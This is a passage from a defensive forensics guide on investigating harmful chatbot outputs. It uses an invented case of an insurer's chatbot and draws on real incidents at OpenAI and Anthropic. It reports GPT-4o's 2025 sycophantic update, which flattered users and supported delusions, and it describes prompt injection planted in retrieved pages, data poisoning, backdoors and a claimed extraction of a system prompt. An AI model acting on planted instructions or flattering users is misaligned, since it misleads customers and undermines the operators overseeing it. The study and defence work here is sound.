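*P*(attack | alert) = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

where *b* is the share of requests that are attacks, *s* is the share of attacks that the detector catches and *f* is the share of innocent requests that it flags. When attacks are rare, almost everything depends on *f*. For half the alerts in this example to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 20,000.

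Checking the flagged requests with a second detector may help less than expected. If its errors were independent of the first one's and it had the same error rates, about 49 attacks and 100 false alerts would remain. But two detectors that analyze the same text are likely to wrongly flag the same innocent requests, such as one in which a customer quotes a scam email to ask whether it is genuine.

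The same alert is much stronger evidence of an attack when there are other reasons for suspicion. Suppose one in 20 confirmed complaints about answers that favour a named firm involves an attack. If the detector's error rates also hold for these cases, an alert raises the chance of an attack from 5% to 84%. The insurer could therefore ignore most isolated alerts and still run the detector on every serious complaint. The example's figures are invented, and a real operator rarely knows how many attacks it receives.

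False alerts also limit how widely one can apply Microsoft's advice that escalating a case unnecessarily does little harm. The advice is sensible for an employee with a worrying complaint, but an automatic rule that escalated all 10,000 false alerts would make that complaint hard to find.

### Evidence from Microsoft's cloud services

Chen, Yan and colleagues provide rare figures on how generative AI incidents unfold. They took incidents from Microsoft's internal records between June 2020 and February 2024, and identified those related to generative AI by the service involved or by words such as "GPT" in the title. They compared these hundreds of thousands of incidents with the same number from other cloud services. To study symptoms, causes and remedies more closely, they selected high-severity incidents with a detailed explanation of the root cause, and two researchers labelled them by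 hand.

In the high-severity group, 49.8% of incidents involved degraded performance and 35.7% involved failed deployments. The other 14.5% involved invalid outputs, where the service appeared to work but returned something wrong. Most of these were poor-quality responses, and the rest came from content filters that let harmful text through or blocked legitimate text. The 14.5% is a share of high-severity incidents and does not measure how often an individual answer is wrong.

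People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other services. Automated monitors found the rest, but 11.0% of their reports were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Users often had to report problems such as invalid outputs, because monitors look mainly for failures such as failed requests and slow responses.

Mitigation, or stopping an incident's effects, also took longer for generative AI services. Chen, Yan and colleagues report that it took 1.83 times as long as for other services, although their published averages of 1.12 and 0.65 give a ratio of about 1.72. The averages are in arbitrary units because Microsoft's policy required the researchers to hide the real durations. The gap may exist partly because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

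A successful fix often did not reveal the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the high-severity incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. They frequently used quicker measures, such as returning to an earlier version, and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention. If the insurer's chatbot stops recommending the plumber, the responder should not assume that whatever was changed last had caused the problem. Symptoms were also a poor guide to the cause. For instance, a worn-out processor could produce gibberish that a responder might first blame on the model.

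The insurer cannot learn from the study how many bad outputs come from attacks, because it has no root-cause category for them, although one example involves a malicious user who got around a limit on batch size. The close analysis also excludes incidents without a detailed root cause, which a responder would class as unknown. All the data come from one company and end in early 2024, and each incident was labelled with only its most prominent symptom and cause. The categories are fairly dependable, since the two researchers reached kappa scores of about 0.9, but those scores come from the best of several rounds of labelling.

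### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared tasks before release, were generally positive. In a small A/B test, which compares versions on real users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. It had to choose between the positive test results and a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

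The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of excessive praise, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. After monitoring feedback and internal signals for two days, OpenAI concluded on April 27 that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On April 28 it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

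*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to OpenAI's relying too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller explanation three days later. During training, a model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward, which combines several signals. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

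The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. People often like flattery, so OpenAI would have seen a high approval rating from either a better model or a more flattering one. The company's written rules were a better guide. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the section on sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Flattery had become typical output even though the rules never permitted it, and testing the model against those rules could have shown this before release.

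An outside investigator would have had trouble identifying the cause. Fortune also describes a hacker, Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the updated model's system prompt. He compared it with the prompt after the rollback and found changes that might explain the flattery. But a model can output a false system prompt, and OpenAI had edited the real one as an emergency fix, so some of the changes may have been part of that fix. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently and later admitted that its release notes lacked detail. Even without the explanation about rewards, "model change" would have been the right provisional class, because the behavior shifted suddenly across many users and there was no sign of an attacker.

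### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next question. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had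 at least one message sent to the wrong server. A responder who scored severity from the initial 0.8% would have badly underestimated how many people the problem would eventually affect.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic installed on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who wrote in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the reply. An investigator could easily mistake such output for tampering, although no attacker was involved.

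The third had a history going back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero and installed a workaround. They removed it in late August 2025, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. Whether this bug appeared depended on the batch size, which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

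Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, did not detect the decline. The faults overlapped and caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company did not immediately connect them to the traffic change, which had seemed routine.

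Anthropic's public explanations changed as it learned more. In an early notice quoted by Willison (2025), it blamed a software rollout for 56.5 hours of poor quality in Claude Opus 4.1. By September 9, Willison records, it was describing two separate bugs as resolved. Three days later it found that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, according to its public status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). It published its full account of three faults on September 17. Each notice was reasonable when the company wrote it, but a customer who closed a case after the September 9 announcement might have missed affected answers from Opus 3.

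Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the faulty configuration. It removed the code that had exposed the third bug and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. This was sound because reversing the change had little downside, and failure to reproduce an intermittent bug is weak evidence that it is absent. The third bug remains a suspected cause for Sonnet 4, though.

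Some users had accused Anthropic of deliberately lowering quality to save money. The company denied this and gave a different, detailed technical explanation. Customers cannot check the server records behind that explanation or OpenAI's.

### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic traced the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it again says that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation.

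On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long delays could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users said the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26, the company introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its previous choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It fixed the bug on April 10.

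On April 16, Anthropic made the third change, a system prompt instruction telling Claude to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

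Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the deletion bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 with access to the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The engineers already knew that these changes contained a bug, so the trial does not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on ordinary code.

These complaints would not have fitted a single provisional class. The reasoning setting and the prompt instruction worked as Anthropic intended and belong under model change, but the deleted reasoning was a fault. Anthropic reversed the first change on April 7, but the bug remained for another three days, and any user who had resumed an idle session could still have had good reason to complain. The insurer should likewise classify each complaint separately until it has evidence that they share a cause, because one customer's false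 repair condition may come from a planted sentence and another's from the model alone.

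## Limiting harm without destroying evidence

Most ways of stopping a generative system from causing harm also change what an investigator needs to examine. The insurer's responder may destroy evidence by deleting a suspect help page, but if the page stays up until the investigation ends, more customers may overpay the plumber. The responder can usually avoid this choice by first cutting customers off from the chatbot, then copying whatever is about to change, and then making repairs.

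Shutting down a system before its memory has been captured can destroy evidence, even when waiting for the capture would take only a fraction of a second. In *CUSTOS*, Srinivasan and Paramadilok (2026) tested this on containers, the isolated packages in which companies run much of their cloud software. They planted an item in a container's memory, then started a memory capture and a forced shutdown at the same moment. They lost the item in all 1,000 trials. When they made the shutdown wait for the capture to finish, they recovered the item in all 1,000, and the wait added only 0.14 seconds. Periodic snapshots recovered long-lived evidence but missed an item that existed only briefly.

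The containers ran ordinary software. Delaying the shutdown does not help if an attacker destroys the evidence. The insurer would also need minutes, not a fraction of a second, to copy its documents. If 12 customers an hour ask about burst pipes, leaving the chatbot open during a ten-minute copy exposes two more of them to harm. A maintenance page in front of the chatbot prevents this by keeping customers out, and the software behind it can keep running while the responder makes the copy.

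### What each measure changes

The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a company that controls its own application but rents the model.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | What to copy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up a maintenance page | Minutes | Customers lose the service, and an attacker may notice | Nothing, if the software behind it keeps running |
| Shut down the software | Minutes | Memory and temporary files disappear | Memory if possible, temporary files, recent logs |
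| Filter certain inputs or outputs | Minutes to an hour | Reworded text gets through, and some honest questions fail | Filter settings, examples of unfiltered output |
| Limit the number of requests | Minutes | Fewer customers get any answer, good or bad | Current limits and traffic counts |
| Disable a tool or revoke a key | Minutes | Other services that share the key may fail | Permissions, active sessions, recent tool calls |
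| Edit the system prompt | Minutes | Answers to unrelated questions may change | The exact old prompt and the recorded context |
| Return to an earlier version | Minutes for the insurer's own settings, a day or more for a provider's model | Useful fixes disappear too | Settings, version names, fresh output from the current version |
| Clean the retrieval store | Minutes for one page, hours to rebuild the index | Planted text disappears, and searches return different pages | Documents, index, edit history |

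Filtering the output does relatively little damage to the evidence, because the model, prompt and documents stay unchanged. The insurer could block any answer that names a plumbing firm and give the customer a telephone number instead. It should keep recording the unfiltered answers, because the investigator wants to count the ones that the filter blocks. If the chatbot can issue refunds, the responder should disable the refund tool first, since it may act before any text reaches the filter.

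Editing the system prompt changes the context for every later answer. Responders may be tempted to do it because it takes a minute and often seems to work. If the false condition then stops appearing, they still do not know whether it came from the model, a document or the old prompt, and they cannot find out without a copy of that prompt.

Before returning to an earlier model, the responder should replay the customer's recorded context on the current one, with the tools disconnected so that no replay sends a real email or payment. The provider may withdraw the current version, so this could be the last opportunity to test it. If the false condition appears in 2% of responses, 200 replays have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once.

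Cleaning a retrieval store needs the most care. The store usually holds its own copy of each page, cut into passages, along with embeddings, lists of numbers that let the software search by meaning. Deleting a page from the website may leave the planted passage in the store, where the chatbot can still find it. Rebuilding the store will remove the passage but may destroy the only surviving copy. The responder can instead exclude the page from the chatbot's searches and leave the stored text in place. European law also restricts altering some high-risk systems before the authorities have been told.

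### Microsoft's three stages

Microsoft divides remediation into three stages. In the first hour, responders reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend these measures, sometimes to thousands of related items, which requires automation. They then fix the source, for example by adjusting the model or updating the classifiers that detect harmful text, which can take longer because the earlier measures limit the harm in the meantime.

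In the first hour, the insurer might send all questions about repairs to a telephone line. Over the next day, staff would search the logs for other invented conditions and check every page the same person edited. As a lasting fix, the insurer might require a second employee to approve any text copied from an outside website.

Microsoft wants investigation to proceed alongside containment, but its three stages do not include copying evidence before each change, so the insurer should add that step. It should also record the exact time of every change and avoid making several at once. If the responder removes a page and edits the prompt in the same minute, and the false answers stop, nobody can tell which change stopped them.

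After each stage, Microsoft adds a watch period of sustained testing and monitoring under varied conditions, because a single good answer from a variable system shows little. Microsoft does not say how long the period should last, but the insurer can calculate it from the failure rate it will accept. To show with 95% confidence that the false condition now appears in fewer than 0.2% of answers, the insurer needs about 1,500 answers without a failure. If 40 customers a day ask about burst pipes, that takes 38 days. Test prompts could produce that many answers overnight, but they would cover fewer of the ways customers phrase the question.

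### Deployment corrections, a proposal from 2023

The developer of a model has more ways to contain harm than the insurer does. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They were concerned with catastrophic risks that appear only after release, such as a model that turns out to help people design pathogens. They grouped the developer's options under five headings:

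- restrictions on users, such as blocking some people or serving only an approved list
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or shortening the context the model can read
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or access to outside tools
- shutdown, from withdrawing the model to destroying it

The proposal's process is based on NIST's 2012 guide and has four parts: preparation; monitoring and analysis; execution; and recovery and follow-up. A developer can combine measures to limit the disruption. In one hypothetical case, a company discovers that people are using its model to run a campaign for destabilising a small country. It restores an hourly limit on prompts but exempts approved customers such as emergency services.

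O'Brien and colleagues recognised that withdrawing a model becomes harder as more businesses rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues therefore proposed that developers arrange fallbacks and reserve the right in their contracts to restrict access. Their proposal applies only to models that the developer serves through an interface it controls, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

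Some of the proposal's measures for stopping harm make investigation harder. Decommissioning can include destroying the model's data and systems, which would leave little to examine in the root-cause analysis that the proposal calls for afterwards. Milder corrections also affect evidence. If a provider responds to an attack by shortening the context window, the insurer's replays may no longer include the planted sentence, even though the insurer has changed nothing. A customer should therefore ask its provider for notice of such measures as well as a fallback.

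### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will vanish soonest. RFC 3227, an internet guideline from 2002, orders evidence from the processor and memory to disks and archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a nine-step order for AI systems, which is given here along with what a company that rents its model can usually access.

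| Evidence, most volatile first | How an investigator loses it | What the insurer can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory: the model's intermediate calculations on a graphics or similar chip | The same or the next request overwrites it | Nothing |
| 2. The assembled context | It goes when the request ends | A copy, if its software saved one |
| 3. Network and tool traffic in transit | It is gone on delivery | A copy, if capture was already running |
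| 4. Memory of the host computer and agent software | A restart clears it | Its own servers only |
| 5. Serving and inference logs | They expire, or nobody switched them on | Its own logs, and the provider's on request |
| 6. Retrieval store | Staff edit or re-index it | All of it, if the insurer runs the store |
| 7. Agent memory and records of tool calls | The agent adds to or replaces them | Whatever the agent software keeps |
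| 8. Model weights and saved checkpoints | The provider retires or deletes them | Nothing without the provider |
| 9. Training data and records of how the model was made | These seldom change | Nothing without the developer |

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. But responders almost always arrive too late to collect the evidence in the top three rows. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery of accelerator memory largely aspirational with current tools, and it would usually require instrumentation installed before the incident. The context and the traffic survive only if someone had already arranged to record them.

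The durable evidence, by contrast, usually belongs to someone else. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can save its logs, prompts and documents, and can show that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. Only the provider can connect the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator who arrives later has transcripts and a version name, and learns that the provider has since updated the model.

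Because the case is invented, it can illustrate who would need to cooperate but can't show how often such investigations succeed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has evaluated across real investigations.

Their order is best treated as a default, because local settings can change it. A log kept for 90 days is at less risk of being lost than a help page that a colleague plans to rewrite this afternoon. The responder's own plans can also change the order. Once somebody decides to rebuild the retrieval store, it becomes the most urgent thing to copy, even though it is sixth on the list.

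### Copying material that keeps changing

Unlike a disk in a locked cupboard, a retrieval store, an agent's memory or a provider's service may change from one week to the next, so an investigator needs a snapshot, a copy of the state at a known time. If the software writes to the store during copying, the snapshot may combine an old index with new documents. The responder should pause updates or use the database's snapshot function, which is designed to give a consistent copy.

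The responder then computes a digest of every file in the snapshot, lists the digests with the file names, and computes a digest of the list. These digests will reveal any later alteration, but not changes made before the files were copied. Suppose the customer received the answer on Monday, a colleague edited the help page on Wednesday, and the responder copied it on Friday. The digest can show that the copy hasn't changed since Friday, but the copy still differs from the page the chatbot read on Monday.

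To identify the exact text the search fetched, the insurer needs the document digest that its chatbot logged on Monday. The responder can compute digests for the old versions in the backups until one matches. This works even if the page has changed several times since Monday. If the log has only the page's name, the responder has to rely on edit times, and an edit made directly in the database may not have recorded one.

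Chain of custody is the record of who accessed evidence, when and why, from collection to presentation in court. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that people can copy, move or alter digital evidence without leaving a visible trace, so the written record needs a technical check such as a digest. It also distinguishes detecting an alteration from identifying who made it. A changed digest shows that the file has changed, but the insurer needs individual accounts and access logs to tell whether the responder, an administrator or an intruder changed it.

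When material keeps changing, the insurer should treat each snapshot as a separate item and record its time, source, copying method and maker. It should keep the original snapshot in storage that the response team cannot overwrite. Sending the digest of the list to an outside lawyer the same day takes almost no effort and would prevent the insurer from replacing the whole set later without detection.

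Custody is harder when several companies' agents exchange messages, since no company has the whole record. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) describes a prototype for agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol. The prototype links selected records into one signed trace, which an investigator can later check offline. It does not include the evidence store or its access and retention controls, so the companies would still have to agree on who keeps the trace.

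### Proving which model answered

The insurer can copy its own documents, but for the model it usually has only the name that the provider reported. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that a log on Amazon Bedrock proves that a request took place but not which weights answered it. (The Bedrock log also keeps text only up to 100 KB and moves anything longer to separate storage, so a responder who copies the log alone could miss the longest contexts.)

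A model's name can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. In 2025, Anthropic's systems sent requests to misconfigured servers, and the model's name would not have revealed this. Some resellers are less honest. Zhang and colleagues found reseller endpoints that failed their identity check, and three more whose answers differed substantially from the official model's.

To remedy this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable link between an output and the system that produced it. Companies have already built parts of this capability, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun present it as missing.

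Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from secure enclaves, describes the most complete working example for weights. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose hardware can sign a report of the software it loaded at startup. Model weights load later, so an ordinary report does not cover them. Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, handles this in several steps:

1. It splits the model's files into 4 KB blocks, computes a digest of each, and combines the digests repeatedly until a single root digest remains.
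2. It puts the root digest into the enclave's startup settings, which the signed report covers.
3. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the operating system checks it against the root digest and refuses to load a block that does not match.
4. The customer compares the root digest in the report with one computed independently from the published weights.

Tinfoil reports that the checks make loading about 80% slower on a fast disk, but that the model runs at full speed afterwards. If the weights are private, customers cannot compute the root digest themselves, but they can check that it stays the same from one request to the next. A developer could therefore keep a model's weights private and still prove that they had not changed.

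Even if investigators know the weights, they can connect them to the insurer's answer only if the provider issues a signed receipt with each response. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in the draft *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format that contains digests of the model, the request and the response, but warns that these digests do not prove that the model produced that response. The enclave's own report also usually dates from startup, and the format does not cover the graphics processors on which large models normally run. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, offers a narrower prototype that signs the link between a request and its output. It could show the insurer whether an intermediary had altered the text, but not which weights the provider used or whether it had added a hidden prompt.

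At least one live service already provides signed receipts, as Phala's *Attestation report* documents. Customers should read the details, because the attestation may not cover the model itself. In an outside check of another deployment, Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined an attested gateway on a route used by Venice, an AI service. He verified much of the chain, but found that the measurements left out the serving software and the model weights, so they could not establish which model answered.

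Attestation also does not make an output repeatable. In a small experiment, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) showed that an attacker could not attach a forged outcome to a valid hardware report. The experiment used synthetic evidence and a stand-in for the model file. With a real model, a receipt backed by such a report would still identify the system for the investigator to replay.

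How much a customer should trust these schemes is disputed. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), enclaves shift trust to the chip maker, and a receipt is only a statement signed by the party under suspicion. This objection is serious if the insurer suspects its provider of cheating, but it matters less if the provider is honest and the insurer wants to know whether Monday's model was the same as Friday's.

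Mathematical proofs of the computation would require less trust, but they are slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that one system, zkLLM, takes up to 15 minutes to produce a single proof and handles models of up to 13 billion parameters. All the proof schemes the paper reviews need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the customer of a closed model can only compare new samples with old ones. The insurer should save any receipt on the day, because it may not be able to get one later.

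### What an agent leaves on disk

An AI agent that runs on a company's own computer leaves more evidence that investigators can access. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can send emails, control a browser and run commands. OpenClaw stores its files locally, although the language model behind it usually runs elsewhere.

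The researchers installed OpenClaw, an AI agent, on a virtual machine and saved an image of the whole disk. They then performed an action, such as setting up the agent or giving it a task, and saved another image. They used software to compare consecutive images and find changed timestamps and files that the action had created, deleted, renamed or modified. After filtering out the operating system's routine activity, they read the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had told the agent to do.

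They sorted the traces into five groups:

| Group | Examples in OpenClaw | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text returned by the model provider | Why the agent may have chosen an action |
| Identity and configuration | Model name, permissions, personality files, old settings | What the agent was able to do |
| Knowledge | Daily notes, user profile, search index | What it may have known |
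| Communication | Messages, attachments, channel settings | Who asked for what, and what they saw |
| Actions | Tool calls and results, scheduled jobs | What the agent did |

The session transcripts were the richest source of evidence because they recorded messages, tool calls and results together. Deleting a session only renamed its transcript. An investigator could also recover an earlier version of a file from the transcript if the agent had read or written it, but not if the user had edited the file directly.

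Gruber and Hilgert could not make the agent behave identically across runs, even when they held constant every variable they controlled. Configuration files, credentials and folder layout were the same in every run, but the model's reasoning, its choice of tools and the notes it wrote for itself varied. For example, when asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of periodic tasks. An investigator who looked only for a scheduled job might wrongly conclude that nobody had requested a reminder.

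The study also found that OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when the logging software starts or somebody changes its settings. A responder who restarts the agent, or switches on more detailed logging to help the investigation, could therefore erase these logs. The logs matter because a tool call that appears in them but not in the transcript may show that somebody edited the transcript.

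Even a complete disk image would not contain the exact context the model received, because OpenClaw did not store it. The reasoning was incomplete too, because some providers return only a summary of it.

The experiments covered only one version of OpenClaw, on Debian Linux. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine memory or network traffic, or test how long the traces survive. All the traces in published lists for Microsoft's AutoGen and the ChatGPT mobile app fitted their five groups, but they did not examine those systems themselves. File locations may change as OpenClaw develops, so an investigator should check them against the installed version.

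### The first hour for a company that rents its model

This checklist assumes the company controls its own application, documents and logs. If people are in immediate danger or money is leaving an account, step 2 comes first.

1. Put one person in charge and start a written timeline of every action, with the time and the name of whoever took it.
2. Stop the harm with the measure that changes least. Put up a maintenance page, filter the output or disable the dangerous tool, but leave the software running.
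3. Suspend automatic log deletion, document updates, scheduled restarts and software releases. Check beforehand that changing a log setting will not trigger a clean-up.
4. Export the affected conversation with its full context, unfiltered output, tool calls, request identifiers and any provider receipt. Include long texts that the log keeps in separate storage.
5. Copy the retrieval store, system prompt, settings, filters, permissions and agent memory, along with their edit histories.
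6. Compute digests of the copies, put one set where the response team cannot alter it, and send the digest of the list to someone outside the team.
7. Ask the provider in writing to preserve its logs, routing records and the model version for those requests. Ask what has changed since the incident and how long the version will remain available.
8. Replay the recorded context on the current system with its tools disconnected, and keep every response, including the harmless ones.
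9. If the first measure is too weak or too disruptive, make one further change, record the time and run the same test again.
10. Write down what is missing, who might still have it and when they are likely to delete it.

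## Finding what caused the output

Once the insurer has saved the context, documents and settings, an investigator can test explanations for the answer about the plumber. The saved evidence will often fit more than one explanation, so for each one the investigator needs evidence that would be unlikely if the closest competing explanation were true.

### The rival causes

| Cause | Nearest rival | Evidence that separates them |
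|---|---|---|
| Benign failure | Poisoned training data | The errors vary and favour nobody in particular, and unrelated models make similar ones |
| Prompt injection | Corrupted retrieval store | Text in the context tells the model what to do, and the output stops when only that instruction is removed |
| Corrupted retrieval store | Benign failure | A retrieved page contains the false statement or belongs to another product, and the correct page stops the output |
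| Poisoned training data | Benign failure | The output recurs in a clean context, favours one party or follows one trigger, and stops in a model trained without the suspect examples |
| Changed model or configuration | Serving fault | The output follows the new version or setting on every server, and stops when the old one returns |
| Serving fault | Changed model or configuration | Servers with the same version and settings behave differently |
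| Tool failure | Benign failure | The log shows an error or a wrong result just before the answer, and a correct result stops the output |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of root causes includes benign failure, the null hypothesis that a working model caused harm without an attack. It also includes jailbreaks, in which a user's prompts get a model to break its safety rules, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. A backdoor is especially hard to find by replay because an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may see only normal answers.

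The labels can be misleading. For example, "poisoning" can refer to training data, a retrieval store, an agent's memory or the description of a tool (Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*). The insurer could clean a poisoned page itself but would need the provider to retrain a poisoned model.

Several causes in the table can also apply at once. In an example from the same survey, an attacker puts an instruction in a document that the system will retrieve, hides it with unusual characters, and uses it to reveal the system prompt and operate a tool with too many permissions. One cause can lead to another. CoSAI warns that operators may use customers' inputs as training data, so text an attacker types today could affect a later version of the model. CoSAI wants operators to track which inputs they use for training.

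### Replay as a controlled comparison

Replay can show how much a suspect component contributed, provided the investigator changes one thing at a time. For the insurer's chatbot, the procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the recorded context, model version, temperature and other settings. Feed back the recorded tool results without running the tools again.
2. Decide in advance what counts as the output. Here it is any answer that makes cover depend on using the named plumber, however the chatbot words it.
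3. Run the full context many times and count how often the output appears.
4. Remove or replace one component, run the new context the same number of times, and count again.
5. Mix the two kinds of run in random order, and don't tell whoever scores the answers which kind they are reading.

The random order prevents a provider's update during the test from looking like an effect of the document.

Suppose the false condition appears in 30 of 100 replays with the suspect help page and in 1 of 100 without it. The share of such outputs attributable to the page is

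(0.30 − 0.01) / 0.30 ≈ 0.97.

About one run in 100 would have produced the output without the page, so the page accounts for at least 29 of the 30 outputs. A standard approximation gives a 95% range for this share of about 76% to more than 99%, which is wide because the estimate depends on a single output in the second set. Even at the low end, the page would be the most likely cause.

Now suppose the counts are 3 and 1. The same formula gives 67%, but this rests on a difference of only two outputs. Fisher's exact test shows that chance alone would divide four outputs at least this unevenly between two sets of 100 runs about 62% of the time (p ≈ 0.6), so the investigator has no good evidence that the page had any effect. If the true rates were 3% and 1%, the investigator would need about 760 replays of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

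Removing a whole page changes more than the suspect sentence. It shortens the context, and the search software may fill the gap with another page. Smaller alterations help to separate these effects, as in this set of invented results:

| Context | Replays naming the original plumber, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 30 |
| Suspect page removed | 1 |
| Suspect page kept, planted sentence deleted | 1 |
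| Planted sentence kept, another plumber's name put in | 0, but 28 name the other plumber |
| A different help page removed | 31 |

The third row is evidence that the sentence caused the output and the rest of the page did not. The fourth row is stronger evidence, because the answer changes in the way we would expect if the sentence were the cause. An investigator who tests many components should repeat any surprising result with fresh runs, since some will arise by chance.

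### What the comparison assumes

The 97% figure is reliable only if the recorded context is complete, the two sets differ only in the page, the runs don't influence one another, and the scorer applies the same standard throughout. It describes outputs of this kind from this context as a group, so the customer's own answer could still have been one of the few that the model would have given without the page. Replay cannot identify which ones those are.

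The comparison also assumes that the investigator is testing the model that answered the customer. If the provider has since changed the model, the comparison measures the sentence's effect on the new version. A strong effect makes the sentence a more plausible cause of the original answer, because it shows that the sentence can steer a closely related model. If the output no longer appears, the sentence could still have caused the original answer, because the provider may have made the new version better at ignoring such instructions.

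The insurer can reduce this uncertainty by asking the provider for temporary access to the old version. If that is impossible, consistent results on the insurer's saved test contexts would be evidence, but not proof, that the new result also applies to the old model.

Serving faults can also be hard to reproduce. The third of Anthropic's 2025 bugs appeared only with certain batch sizes and preceding operations, so replays under other conditions might not have triggered it.

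### Tracing an output to injected text

The investigator may know that something in the context caused the output without knowing which part. A long conversation with several retrieved pages might contain 64 passages. Removing each in turn and running 100 replays each time would take 6,400 replays. If only one passage matters, it is faster to remove half the passages at once. If the output stops, the responsible passage is among those removed; otherwise, it is among those that remain. Repeating this on the half that contains it narrows 64 passages to one in six rounds, or about 600 replays.

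Halving can fail when more than one passage affects the output. If an attacker put the same sentence on two pages, removing either one may leave the output unchanged, and the search may end at an unrelated passage. If the output depends on two passages together, the search may find only one. Before accepting the result, the investigator should remove the suspect passage from the full context, and then put it alone into a clean context.

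Some models allow a quicker method that needs no sampling. The investigator calculates the probability of the recorded answer twice, with and without the passage, and compares the logarithms:

*D* = ln *P*(answer | full context) − ln *P*(answer | context without the passage).

A *D* of 3.4 means the passage made the answer about 30 times as probable. Computing *D* requires access to the model's weights, or a service that reports probabilities for text the customer supplies. It applies only to one exact wording. A page that mentions the plumber harmlessly could raise the probability of the plumber's name without making the false condition more likely, so the investigator should confirm a high score by replay.

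After finding the passage, the investigator still has to work out how it entered the context. If the chatbot read it in its notes from an earlier conversation, the investigator has to open that conversation and repeat the search there. Deleting the note might stop this customer's problem, but the page that produced the note could produce another.

### What each level of access allows

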